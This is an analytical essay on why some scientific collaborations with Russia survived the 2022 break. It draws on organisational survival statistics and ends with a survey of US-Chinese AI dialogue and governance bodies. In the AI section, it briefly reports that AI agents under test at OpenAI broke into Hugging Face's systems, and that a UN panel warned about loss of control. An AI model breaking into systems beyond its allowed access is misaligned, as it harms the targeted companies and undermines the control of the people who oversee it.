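The projects that survived 2022 have not visibly carried a political message about the war or restrained anyone either. The Space Station partners have negotiated over seats and propellant, ITER's members over magnets and posts, and Norway and Russia over cod. Even the high-level meeting at Baikonur in July 2026 has no known results outside space flight. A discreet message might leave no public trace, but the claim that these projects serve as a political channel rests more on hope than on evidence.

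Cutting scientific ties has not visibly restrained Russia. CERN warned Russia more than two years in advance that it intended to end their cooperation, and the war continued. Supporters of a break have a stronger argument when they say they do not want to contribute to the war than when they promise that a break will shorten it.

Russia has also been restricting scientific ties. A law of June 2025 requires the security service's approval before foreigners can take part in certain fields of research, according to Orlova. By May 2026 Russia had declared at least 18 Western universities, alliances and academic programmes "undesirable", including Stanford and Yale, and a Russian who works for any of them risks prison.

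The Forum's own principles limit cooperation. Ali and colleagues want institutions to refuse partnerships linked to military aims. They also oppose excluding scientists because of nationality or employer, provided that the scientists agree to do only peaceful civilian research. If Hryn'ova is right about JINR, these principles conflict, because CERN would have to refuse to work with the institute but still accept physicists from it who agreed to that condition. The Forum does not explain who would check that they kept their promise.

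The more modest proposals in *A Science4Peace initiative* (2024) are easier to support. One would let Russians and Belarusians who helped build and run an experiment keep access to its data for civilian research until the experiment ends. This would probably teach them little of military value, since they already know the equipment.

The Forum also has a good case against some of the broader bans. After the invasion, DESY banned joint publications with sanctioned institutes and told its scientists to avoid conferences that those institutes' staff attended, according to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025). It is hard to see what military knowledge the conference rule protects, since the Russian scientists can attend anyway.

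Bans of this kind are also hard to enforce. The Czech Technical University in Prague suspended cooperation with Russian institutions in March 2022. Hrubeš (2026) found in *Pod články vědců ČVUT jsou podepsaní i Rusové z ústavů* that the university's physicists had still co-authored papers with scientists from institutes whose assets the EU had frozen. The university said it would look into it.

### Opponents of the war and young scientists

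Cutting scientific ties can harm the Russians Western governments most want to help. Scientists in Russia who oppose the war lose foreign colleagues who might offer them a job or notice if they disappeared. According to Orlova, Russia is detaining at least 40 scientists and has charged 14 of them with treason. But foreign contact can itself be dangerous, as the arrest of the Arctic researcher Aleksei Dudarev showed, so a joint project may put a Russian colleague at greater risk.

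Cutting ties deprives young scientists of opportunities that older ones had. Sasha Glazov, the DESY physicist from Dubna, told Physics Today that a joint CERN-JINR summer school had inspired him as a student. He expects young physicists without such opportunities to turn to Asia or even to work that supports the Russian military.

One answer is to help such people leave, and many have. Orlova cites estimates that 6,000 to 10,000 scientists have emigrated. By T-invariant's count, at least 129 of the 577 researchers who worked in five schools of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT) in late 2021 have left the country. MIPT, which has close ties to the defence industry and is under Western sanctions, is also losing international links, according to Meduza's *Military research has isolated one of Russia's leading technical universities internationally* (2026).

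Emigrating does not always save a Russian scientist's career. According to Radio Svoboda's *Черная метка паспорта. Как dual-use отправляет российских ученых в Китай*, experimental physicists from Russia are now among the most feared applicants on the academic job market, partly because employers worry about their dual-use skills. Even theorists find work more easily than experimentalists do. Orlova reports that some emigrants have returned to Russia, where conditions in parts of physics, chemistry and mathematics are better than they could expect in the West. A country that shuts out Russian institutes and also makes it hard to hire Russians leaves many Russian scientists with little choice but to work for the Russian state or move to China.

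Western countries have also lost knowledge of Russia. By 2023–24, leading Russian universities had closed or suspended more than 90 per cent of their dual-degree programmes with Western Europe and the United States, mostly in economics, law and international relations. Joint sociological fieldwork has almost stopped. Since this work has little military use, the case for cutting it was weaker than the case for cutting cooperation in nuclear physics.

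Orlova recommends sanctions on people and institutions that directly support the war, along with easier migration for scientists at risk and continued contact with others. This approach fits the evidence better than a general boycott or a general exemption for science. But governments would have to judge each institute, and the Dubna case shows how hard that can be.

### What happened to joint papers

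Co-authored papers are the best available measure of how much cooperation the break ended, although research can take a year or more to be published. Times Higher Education's *Russian research ‘increasingly isolated’ amid Ukraine war* (2024) gives figures from the data company Clarivate on Russia's main partners.

Ding (2026), in *Frontlines and faultlines*, used OpenAlex, an open index of research, to follow Russian and Ukrainian scholars until 2023. Ding counts a paper once for each partner country and leaves out papers with more than 100 authors so that CERN collaborations do not distort the result. The figures in the table are for scholars who stayed in Russia.

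*Evolution of bilateral and multilateral collaboration of EU-14 countries across disciplines, 2010–2024* (Hladchenko, 2026) uses OpenAlex to study papers that nine EU countries co-published with partners including Russia.

| Measure | Source | 2013 | 2021 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian papers with a US co-author | Times Higher Education | | 10.1% | 6.7% (2023) |
| Russian papers with a German co-author | Times Higher Education | | 10.0% | 5.4% (2023) |
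| Russian papers with a Chinese co-author | Times Higher Education | | 7.1% | 7.4% (2023) |
| Share of Russia's foreign links that are with Western and Northern Europe | Ding | 40.65% | 34.99% | 29.99% (2023) |
| Share of Russia's foreign links that are with East and South-East Asia | Ding | 5.46% | | 12.62% (2023) |
| Nine EU countries' rate of collaboration with Russia in physics papers involving several foreign countries | Hladchenko | | 16.9% | 14.8% (2024) |

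Hladchenko found that, outside physics, the nine countries' collaboration rates with Russia stayed fairly stable after 2021, and the rate in medicine rose. Russia is a small partner for most Western countries, so a loss that is serious for Russia may hardly show up in their statistics. According to CISRUS's *The Science of International Collaboration* (2023), Americans took part in 36 per cent of Russia's co-authored papers in medical research in 2020, while Russians took part in only 1.4 per cent of America's. This may explain why Hladchenko's findings seem to contradict the Clarivate figures.

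Russia's scientific collaboration with Western countries was declining well before 2022. Andrey Kalinichev, a Russian-born research director in France who helps run T-invariant, says it has been falling steadily since at least 2005. In Ding's data, Western and Northern Europe's share of Russia's foreign links fell by about 0.7 percentage points a year from 2013 to 2021, and then by 2.5 points a year from 2021 to 2023. At the earlier rate, the share would have fallen by about 1.4 points in those last two years instead of 5. On this rough estimate, more than two thirds of the recent drop is beyond what the earlier trend would have produced.

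Ding warns that the results don't prove the war caused the faster decline, though it is the obvious explanation. The data also end in 2023, when many papers still reported research from before the invasion. Conference papers appear sooner, and Science|Business' *Russian researchers disappear from academic conferences as isolation bites* (2023) counted only 1,023 by Russians in 2022, far fewer than in earlier years.

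The share of Russian papers with a foreign co-author has stayed at around 40 per cent, but the number of these papers has fallen by about half because the total has fallen. Russia's monthly output in Web of Science, a large index of journals, dropped from 6,265 papers in January 2022 to 3,282 two years later, according to Times Higher Education.

The total may exaggerate the damage. United24 Media's *Russia’s science funding drops below 1% of GDP, falling behind globally* reports a much smaller drop of 24 per cent between 2021 and 2024 in Scopus, another index. Russian institutes lost access to both indexes in 2022, so their scientists may also have had less reason to publish in the journals covered by the indexes.

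### The turn to China

Opponents of isolation often warn that it drives Russian science towards China. Russian universities have tried to find new partners there. Since the invasion, Moscow State University has signed more than 80 agreements on joint projects with China, according to Orlova. Skoltech, MIT's former partner, received 22 termination notices from Western partners in 2022 and now has more than 15 agreements with Chinese universities and research centres.

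The publication data show a much smaller turn. China overtook the United States and Germany as Russia's biggest partner in 2023, but mainly because Russia's collaboration with the other two had fallen so far. Science|Business counted 3,538 joint Russian-Chinese papers in 2022 and 3,280 in 2023, and expected late entries to add a few hundred to the 2023 figure. Collaboration with India was also roughly flat. Orlova puts China's share at 22 per cent by 2026 but does not say of what total, so the figure cannot be compared with Clarivate's 7.4 per cent.

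Ding's figures show a long shift towards Asia that started before the invasion. The share of links with West and Central Asian countries, such as Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, also grew, from 2.4 per cent in 2013 to 6.6 per cent in 2023. The newer agreements with China may produce more papers after 2023.

It is also doubtful that China can replace what Russia lost. Orlova thinks isolation has not weakened Russia's natural sciences, because China and the state have partly made up for the loss. But Russia's share of the world's physics papers has fallen from 7.81 to 4.01 per cent, according to www1.ru's *Russia spends 6 times less on science than Israel* (2026), which draws on a statistical yearbook from Moscow's HSE University. Its share in mathematics has fallen even more steeply, from 4.86 to 2.01 per cent. Sanctions on equipment cannot be the main reason for the fall in mathematics, which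 needs little imported equipment. Emigration and Russia's own cuts to science funding probably played a part.

Kalinichev expects Western know-how to keep reaching Russia through Chinese scientists. If so, cutting ties would slow the transfer of knowledge without stopping it. Western scientists would also know less about what Russian scientists were learning, because the two groups would no longer work together.

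## Which features separate the survivors from the rest

The moral arguments for cutting ties explain little about which projects lasted. LSE's *Science diplomacy in times of war* (2022), a blog post from three months after the invasion, urged Western governments to decide case by case. It said continued cooperation with Roscosmos would be hard to justify, because the agency had links to the Kremlin and had moved a cosmonaut training camp to Crimea after the annexation. Yet Roscosmos still flies crews with NASA, while physicists at Russian institutes have lost the use of an X-ray laser near Hamburg. The projects' rules and the damage a break would have done probably explain more than the character of the Russian partner does.

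### The cases side by side

The table compares ten arrangements, roughly in order of how much joint work continues. A "break" means ending or halting Russia's part in that work.

| Case | Leaving and expelling | If nobody decides anything | Harm soon after a break | Who could make the break | Sanctions exemption | Replacing the partner | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Station | One year's notice, no expulsion | Continues to the agreed end date | Danger to crew and station | Any partner, for its own part | Yes | Takes years | Survives in practice |
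| ITER | Notice after ten years, except for the host; no expulsion | Continues to 2042 | Delay and cost only | Nobody without Russia, China and India | Yes, by name | Possible, over years | Survives in practice |
| Norwegian-Russian fisheries commission | Two members, so no expulsion | No quota for next year | Uncontrolled catches | Norway or Russia alone | Yes, for three Norwegian ports | Impossible | Survives in practice |
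| CERN with JINR | Notice every five years | Renews | Little | Two-thirds of CERN's members | None by name | Mostly possible | Survives in practice, reduced |
| Arctic Council | Members can stay away, no expulsion | Stalls, since it needs consensus | Little | Each member, by staying away | None by name | Impossible | Survives, reduced |
| European XFEL and FAIR | No clear ground for excluding Russia | Russia keeps its shares | Little at XFEL, delay at FAIR | Western managers and shareholders | None by name | Possible | Survives mostly on paper |
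| Arctic science agreement of 2017 | Six months' notice | Renews | Gaps in climate records | Each government, under its own rules | None by name | Impossible for Siberian data | Survives mostly on paper |
| ICES | No clause on suspension except for unpaid dues | Continues | Little, since the cod work could move | A majority of members | None by name | Impossible for Barents Sea data | Russia suspended |
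| CERN with Russia | Notice every five years | Renews | Little, after a handover | Two-thirds of CERN's members | None by name | Mostly possible | Terminated |
| ExoMars | Two partners, so no expulsion | Launch goes ahead | Delay and cost only | ESA alone | Yes, from April 2022 | Takes at least six years | Terminated |

A sanctions exemption comes closest to separating the survivors from the rest, but no single feature does so completely. The station, ITER and the fisheries commission all had an exemption, but so did ExoMars, where cooperation ended. Governments also write exemptions for projects they already want to keep, so an exemption partly reflects that decision and is only partly a cause of survival.

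Default rules also fail as a general explanation. JINR's agreement survived because it continued unless someone ended it, but Norway and Russia have no fishing quotas unless they agree on new ones every autumn, and they have still agreed every year. Being hard to replace did not save the ExoMars partnership either.

Two conditions fit the table better. Joint work continued where a break would soon have hurt the governments considering it, as with the space station and the cod fishery. It also continued where supporters of a break lacked the votes to force one and the rules protected the work itself, as at ITER and, less fully, with JINR. The rules at the XFEL and FAIR protected only Russia's shares, and the Arctic Council's consensus rule protected only Russia's seat.

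This explanation was drawn from the same ten cases it explains, so its good fit with them is only weak evidence for it. Of three smaller cases outside the table, two fit and one fits badly. Finland and Russia kept regulating their shared waters, where a break would have done harm quickly, and Germany switched off the eROSITA telescope, which it could do safely and alone. The Central Arctic Ocean fisheries agreement fits badly because its meetings went ahead with Russia, even though no fleet's catch depended on them and the Western parties could have stayed away, as they did from the Arctic Council. China is also a party, which may have made a boycott less attractive.

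### Four matched pairs

Comparing two similar cases can rule out some explanations, because a feature they share cannot be the reason one survived and the other did not.

The closest comparison is between two votes at CERN, where 17 of the 23 members voted to end the agreement with Russia but only 13 voted to end the one with JINR. The same council voted under the same two-thirds rule, and both agreements had five-year renewals, so JINR's international status is the obvious explanation for the difference. But the votes were six months apart, some members had their own ties to JINR, and governments that had already broken with Russia may have felt less need to do so again. The JINR vote count shows that the two-thirds rule protected JINR, because 13 is a majority of 23 but less than two-thirds. Comparing the two votes can't show this, since the same rule applied to both.

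In March 2022 ESA suspended its Mars mission with Roscosmos but kept working with Roscosmos on the Space Station. The difference suggests that the danger to a crew in orbit mattered, because anger at Russia alone would have applied to both projects. But the station also had American, Japanese and Canadian partners, so we cannot tell from these two cases whether ESA would have kept a crewed project that it ran with Russia alone.

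Russia still belongs to ITER, the XFEL and FAIR, but only ITER still relies on its work. In March 2022 AIP, an American physics institute with a science policy news service, reported that ITER had no way to expel Russia and that the two German facilities might not be able to exclude it completely. The three looked rather similar in this respect, so the lack of a way to expel Russia cannot explain why the work continued only at ITER. But ITER also differs in its treaty-assigned parts, its Chinese and Indian members and its named exemption, and FAIR could replace its missing parts more easily, so this comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered.

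ICES and the bilateral fisheries commission both dealt with Barents Sea cod, but ICES suspended Russia by 18 votes to 1, while the commission kept setting quotas. Most ICES members have no share in the cod, whereas both members of the commission would lose from a breakdown. This suggests that cooperation is more likely to survive when only countries with something at stake have a vote. However, the commission divides a catch, which is harder to postpone than the scientific advice ICES gives. The two outcomes also affected each other, since some ICES members might have voted differently if the cod assessment could not have moved out of ICES.

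### How international organisations die

Political scientists have studied survival across hundreds of organisations, which avoids the problem of small numbers but introduces others. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) covers 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) had died.

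Successors replaced 61 of the organisations that ended, members dissolved 58, and 40 merged with or were absorbed by another body. The study counted another 48 as having ended because they had been inactive for more than ten years. Only four ended because their founding treaty expired. Whole organisations therefore very rarely end through expiry, as CERN's agreement with Russia did, partly because few of them have an end date.

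To find out which kinds die sooner, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used a Cox proportional hazards model, which medical researchers also use to compare patients' survival. It describes the risk of dying at age t as

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline risk at that age, each x is a feature of the organisation, and each b measures how much that feature raises or lowers the risk. For technical and scientific organisations b is −0.507, so their risk at any age was about 40 per cent lower than that of otherwise similar economic organisations (e^−0.507 is about 0.60). If organisations with a successor count as alive, b falls to −0.754 and the risk is less than half that of otherwise similar economic organisations.

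*What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) compares the death rates of technical and other international organisations during periods of upheaval. From 1914 to 1923, 11 per cent of technical organisations died, compared with 46 per cent of the others. From 1939 to 1949, the rates were 16 and 38 per cent. During the Great Depression, technical organisations did slightly worse, at 29 per cent compared with 24. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that technical bodies survive wars better because states have built their own systems around common standards and still need services such as weather data and post. These bodies also usually have less effect on the balance of power.

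Older organisations are also more likely to survive. Of the organisations less than ten years old, 55 per cent ceased to exist between 1939 and 1949, twice the overall rate. The Arctic science agreement was less than four years old in February 2022, while the treaties behind the fisheries commission were over 45 years old. This fits the pattern, but the two also differ in many other ways.

These findings measure whether an organisation survives, which it can do even after its hostile members stop cooperating, so they may be less encouraging for science than they seem. The commission that controlled shipping on the Danube counts as a survivor of the First World War, even though Russia, Germany, Austria and Turkey lost their places on it afterwards. By the same measure, CERN and ICES came through 2022 unharmed, although both at least partly failed to keep rivals working together.

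The effect of size shows the same problem. Each additional member is associated with a risk of death about 3 per cent lower, perhaps because successful bodies attract members. Having many members helped CERN and ICES to carry on without Russia, but it did not help Russia to stay. The strongest survivors in the table are small. The fisheries commission has two members and ITER has seven. The statistics also leave out bilateral bodies, and the station would not qualify because it has no international secretariat.

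### Alive, dead or dormant

Many international organisations survive formally but achieve little. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) covered 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013 and classified about 52 per cent as alive, 38 per cent as "zombies" and 10 per cent as dead. A zombie keeps its offices and holds some meetings but makes little progress towards its goals.

Gray used trade to measure progress. A statistical model predicted how much an organisation's members would trade, based on factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. Gray classed an organisation as a zombie if it was still active but its members traded less than predicted, and as dead if it was missing from the *Yearbook of International Organizations* or listed there as inactive.

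Laboratories have no equivalent of predicted trade. A later paper, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026), offers a more flexible test, which compares an organisation's meetings and outputs with its own past. By that standard the Arctic Council is an odd case, because its official meetings stopped but its experts, who could meet online, still publish joint reports. Counting only the official meetings or only the reports would give a misleading picture of how much cooperation survived.

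Gray also argues that dormancy can be useful, because a body that does very little still keeps its legal authority and institutional memory, at low cost. The Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which the United States set up in 1948 to run the Marshall Plan, lost its main purpose when the aid wound down in the 1950s. Its members kept meeting but achieved less and less, and in 1961 they turned it into the OECD, which does quite different work. In 2012 the Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade body, held its first full meeting in eighteen years.

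The Arctic Council's partial return supports this argument, since its members did not have to found a new forum. The XFEL so far does not, since Russia has kept its shares there through more than four years of war without regaining any research time. Dormancy makes cooperation easier to restart once governments want to, but there is little sign that it makes them more willing.

In the 2018 study, an organisation's vitality depended on whether its secretariat could attract good staff and make decisions freely. This does not explain which collaborations survived after 2022. ITER, the International Space Station and the Norwegian-Russian commission all survived, but only ITER has a large international staff. The station has no common secretariat, and the commission depends on officials and scientists from the two countries.

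### Threats, withdrawals and suspensions

Russia has threatened to leave more scientific bodies than it has left. *Caught Between Scylla and Charybdis in The Arctic*, an opinion piece in High North News, lists Russian declarations about leaving the Arctic Council and the Barents fisheries agreement with Norway, and about ending support for the International Space Station. Russia is still in all three.

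Unfulfilled threats to withdraw are common. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) lists 488 exits since 1914, collected mostly from news reports. About 80 per cent were withdrawals and the rest were suspensions. The paper estimates that governments do not carry out about 90 per cent of their threats to withdraw, because a threat is usually a way of bargaining for change. Rogozin's demand that the West lift its sanctions fits this pattern, although he wanted a change in Western policy and had no complaint about the space station's own rules.

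In an earlier study, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) applied the same kind of survival model to 532 organisations between 1909 and 2014, of which 136 died. Withdrawals in general made no clear difference to the risk of death, but after a founding member withdrew, the risk was about five times as high. This estimate is very uncertain, since the study includes only 74 founder withdrawals and the standard error implies a range from about 1.4 to 20 times.

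The study also links withdrawals by economically powerful states to survival. The coefficient is about −37, which would make an organisation's death almost impossible after such a withdrawal. Coefficients this extreme usually occur when no organisation in the data died in the year after a powerful state withdrew, so this one is a poor guide to the size of the effect. It is safer to conclude that most organisations can lose a powerful member and carry on, as CERN has done without Russian institutes.

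In the 2024 study, 40 per cent of states that withdrew later came back, and in the 2026 study about half did. It would be rash to expect the same of Russian science, because those states mostly left by choice and could ask to return, whereas CERN would have to negotiate a new agreement with Russia. Technical cooperation in the Arctic is also "highly unlikely" to return to its post-Cold War norms, according to the Belfer Center (2026), because Russia has moved to a war economy and tightened state control over science and data.

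Research on suspensions gave little reason to expect international bodies to suspend Russia in 2022. Regional organisations suspended members 96 times between 1990 and 2022, mainly over unconstitutional changes of government, according to Grundsfeld's *In the Eye of the Beholder*. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that members tend to protect geopolitically important states from suspension, especially those with a lot of oil, according to the summary in their data record, *Replication Data for: Credible Commitments?*. Russia is important and rich in oil, yet several bodies suspended it within weeks. Members seem to treat a war of conquest in Europe differently from a slide away from democracy.

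*Explaining Variation in the Exclusion of Russia from International Organizations*, by Burmester and von Borzyskowski, is the broadest comparison of how organisations treated Russia. It covers more than 90 bodies in which Russia was a member or observer between 2014 and 2025, and models when each body first acted against Russia and how far it went. It finds that members' preferences and the institution's authority together shape the result. The scientific cases look similar. ICES members used their power to suspend Russia, while the seven Western Arctic states, which had no such power, stayed away.

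### Where published comparisons disagree

Researchers disagree about which bodies suspended Russia. Stieger (2023), a thesis on the regional councils of the Baltic, the Barents Sea and the Arctic, says that all three suspended Russia's membership. The Arctic law specialists Koivurova and Shibata say that the Arctic Council's other members only paused their own participation. They are right in law, but Stieger's account reasonably describes what Russia experienced in March 2022, when nobody would meet with it. A researcher who codes the case as a suspension will conclude that consensus rules give little protection, which is the opposite of what coding it as a pause would suggest.

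Koivurova and Shibata expected treaties to protect cooperation better than declarations, whereas Lapenko treats legal obstacles largely as an excuse. The cases in the table don't much support either view in its simple form. ICES suspended Russia despite having a treaty, and CERN kept its agreement with JINR even though a majority wanted to end it. Voting rules explain these cases better than whether the founding document is a treaty or a declaration.

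Cramer, who studies the politics of large research facilities, argues that the invasion wore away the political foundations of Europe's big science collaborations and that a period dating from the end of the Second World War may be closing. The survival of some projects is consistent with her argument. All of them began before 2022, and good rules can keep an old project going long after governments are no longer willing to start a new one.

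### One war and one coalition

Ten cases are too few to separate the effects of the six features in the table. Even if each feature were only a yes or no, there would be 64 possible combinations. The features also tend to occur together. ITER has a treaty with no provision for expelling members, members outside the Western coalition, contributions in kind and a sanctions exemption, and any of these could explain its survival.

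The choice of cases probably makes survival look more common than it was. All ten are large or well known, and large institutions are less likely to close. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) found only 21 deaths of major organisations since 1815 and much higher death rates among minor ones. Hundreds of small partnerships between universities ended in 2022 with hardly any public record. A fair sample would include many of them, and they may have failed more because of problems with bank transfers than because of their voting rules.

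The reaction to the invasion was also unusual. *Outcasting the aggressor*, a legal study, calls Russia's exclusion from international organisations almost unprecedented and names apartheid-era South Africa as the nearest comparison. Science|Business' *The conduct of science in times of war* (2022) calls the restrictions on science unprecedented in their nature and breadth. Western governments acted largely together, and the Belfer Center notes that the seven other Arctic states began to behave more like a bloc. If Western governments had been divided, bodies that needed a large majority to break with Russia would probably have kept it more often, and bodies that needed unanimity for every new step might have stalled sooner.

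In most of these cases, Western governments wanted the break and Russia wanted to stay. The record is therefore much better evidence about rules against expulsion than about rules against leaving. ITER's treaty would require Russia to pay its full share of construction costs if it left, but Russia has not tried to leave, so nobody knows whether that obligation would stop a government determined to do so.

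## Present AI cooperation between rival states and how easily it can be ended

Unlike ITER's members, the United States and China could leave any AI body they share without owing each other anything. Most of these bodies are also very new. The UN's scientific panel on AI first met in March 2026, and the American and Chinese governments set up their AI dialogue in September.

Governments also cooperate on AI through a network of testing institutes, an international scientific report, a new organisation in Shanghai and the committees that write technical standards. Only some of these include both the United States and China. Russia belongs to the Shanghai organisation and sits on the standards committees, but is not part of the American-Chinese talks or the network of institutes.

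### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials first met for formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

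The next official talks took place more than two years later. In July 2026, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the coming round as the first under the Trump administration. This gap is the clearest past interruption in AI cooperation between the two countries, and it happened without a crisis. The change of president in January 2025 and the poor match in Geneva probably contributed. Neither government had to withdraw from anything, because the Geneva meeting had not committed them to another meeting.

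The talks resumed in New York in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying they took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led them. The AI talks therefore share negotiators and a timetable with tariff negotiations, and a trade dispute could stop them even if both governments still wanted to talk about AI.

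Later that month, during President Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a standing dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The founding terms are a few sentences in separate American and Chinese statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and says both leaders agreed to use that term. The Chinese statement still uses "AI". Both governments promised another exchange, "by November 2026" in the White House's wording and "in November 2026" in the Chinese government's.

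These differences are small, but they show how little either government has committed to. The stated purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits. The statements set no term or notice period and create no secretariat, so either government could end the dialogue immediately by declining to meet.

The Trump administration seems to want it this way. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

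### Warnings about AI incidents

The incident channel could become the hardest part of the arrangement to give up. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that the American company OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another American company, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. If an American laboratory's agents broke into a Chinese company, the Chinese government might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick warning from the US government could prevent a dangerous reaction.

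The channel is still mostly a plan. Stan notes that the White House did not say what would count as an incident, although American officials had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. By mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

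Even a working AI hotline would be easy to shut down, because neither side would lose anything until there was an incident. The hotline might go unused for years, whereas Norway and Russia need each other's cod data every year. In an emergency, the rival governments could also call each other through their embassies or armed forces, though perhaps more slowly.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a more ambitious agenda for the dialogue itself, including how to assess advanced models before their release and how to keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Regular work of this kind would give engineers on both sides a reason to keep meeting.

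Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. By Bessent's account, they agreed that humans should always be involved in decisions about major military operations that use AI. This pledge covers each country's own conduct and requires no joint work. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that competition would not affect the military pledge, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

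That week is mildly encouraging because the leaders could still discuss AI just after one had restricted the other's access to computing. But new chip controls are now routine and fall far short of a political rupture. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington could strain relations further. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

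Some American computing hardware still reaches China. Bessent said that China may buy Nvidia's H200, the company's second-tier AI chip, under licence, but had ordered few. The United States can restrict this trade on its own, and neither country has used the chips in a joint project.

### The testing institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI models, and these institutes have their own network. Neither China nor Russia belongs to it. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) lists the network's ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

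The members founded the group in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At their December 2025 meeting in San Diego, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. American politics probably contributed too, since the Trump administration had already removed "safety" from the name of the US institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

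The network has no treaty, and a member could leave by ceasing to attend. The United States has stayed, and NIST (2026), the agency that houses the American institute, said the institute would keep advocating "for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

The network's members exchange staff time and testing methods, and met again in Seoul in 2026. They work on how to find out what a model can do before releasing it, which is the technical side of what Bessent wants to discuss with China. But evaluation specialists do this work in the network, while finance and trade officials lead the talks with China. The network could survive a break with China or Russia unharmed because it has no links with either country.

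### Two panels of scientists

China takes part in the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Governments commissioned it at a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the independent experts who write it. About 30 governments, including the United States and China but not Russia, nominated people to an advisory panel for the first full edition, published in January 2025.

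The United States did not back the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, but Bengio's team published it anyway in February 2026. A government that withdraws support can therefore make the report less authoritative without stopping it. Britain could do more harm by withdrawing, because it provides the secretariat.

Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel has a firmer legal basis than the Safety Report. The UN General Assembly established it by resolution on 26 August 2025, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Its 40 experts serve for three years as individuals, not as delegates of their countries.

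The United States opposed the panel's appointment in February 2026 but lost the vote by 117 to 2. It could not block the panel, because the General Assembly decides by majority. Opponents would need to win a vote there to close the panel early.

The panel has worked quickly. It released a preliminary report on 1 July, days before governments met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In September it published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in, in which it concluded that stopping the agents that time did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable ones. The panel could publish this about an American company even though the US government had voted against the panel's appointment.

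Still, the protection covers the panel more than the scientists on it. A government cannot recall a citizen who sits as an individual expert, but it can press them to resign or stop answering emails. It may even arrest a scientist, as Russia did with the Arctic researcher Aleksei Dudarev.

The panel could also survive but lose its influence. Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* warns that scientific bodies of this kind wither when they fail to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. Its author, Tony Oweke, used to represent a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. If the panel stopped work now, governments would lose a common source of evidence, but the United States and China would still have their own scientists and much better access to their own companies' models.

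### China's organisation in Shanghai

China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Indonesia among the founding members. The founders also include Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela, and most are in Asia or Africa, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

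At least five more countries signed on 31 July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam. The United States has not joined.

On paper this is the strongest of the new bodies. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation, so its members are states joined by a treaty. But states that sign a treaty of this kind are usually not bound by it until they also ratify it. Xinhua's summary of the agreement covers the organisation's aims and headquarters but not how members can leave.

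*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a regional communications body to which Russia belongs, lists better access to AI technology and services for members among the organisation's aims. If China supplies computing or models through the organisation, poorer members could come to depend on them, and leaving would then hurt those members immediately. The organisation is too new for any member to lose much by leaving, and its work has had no known interruption.

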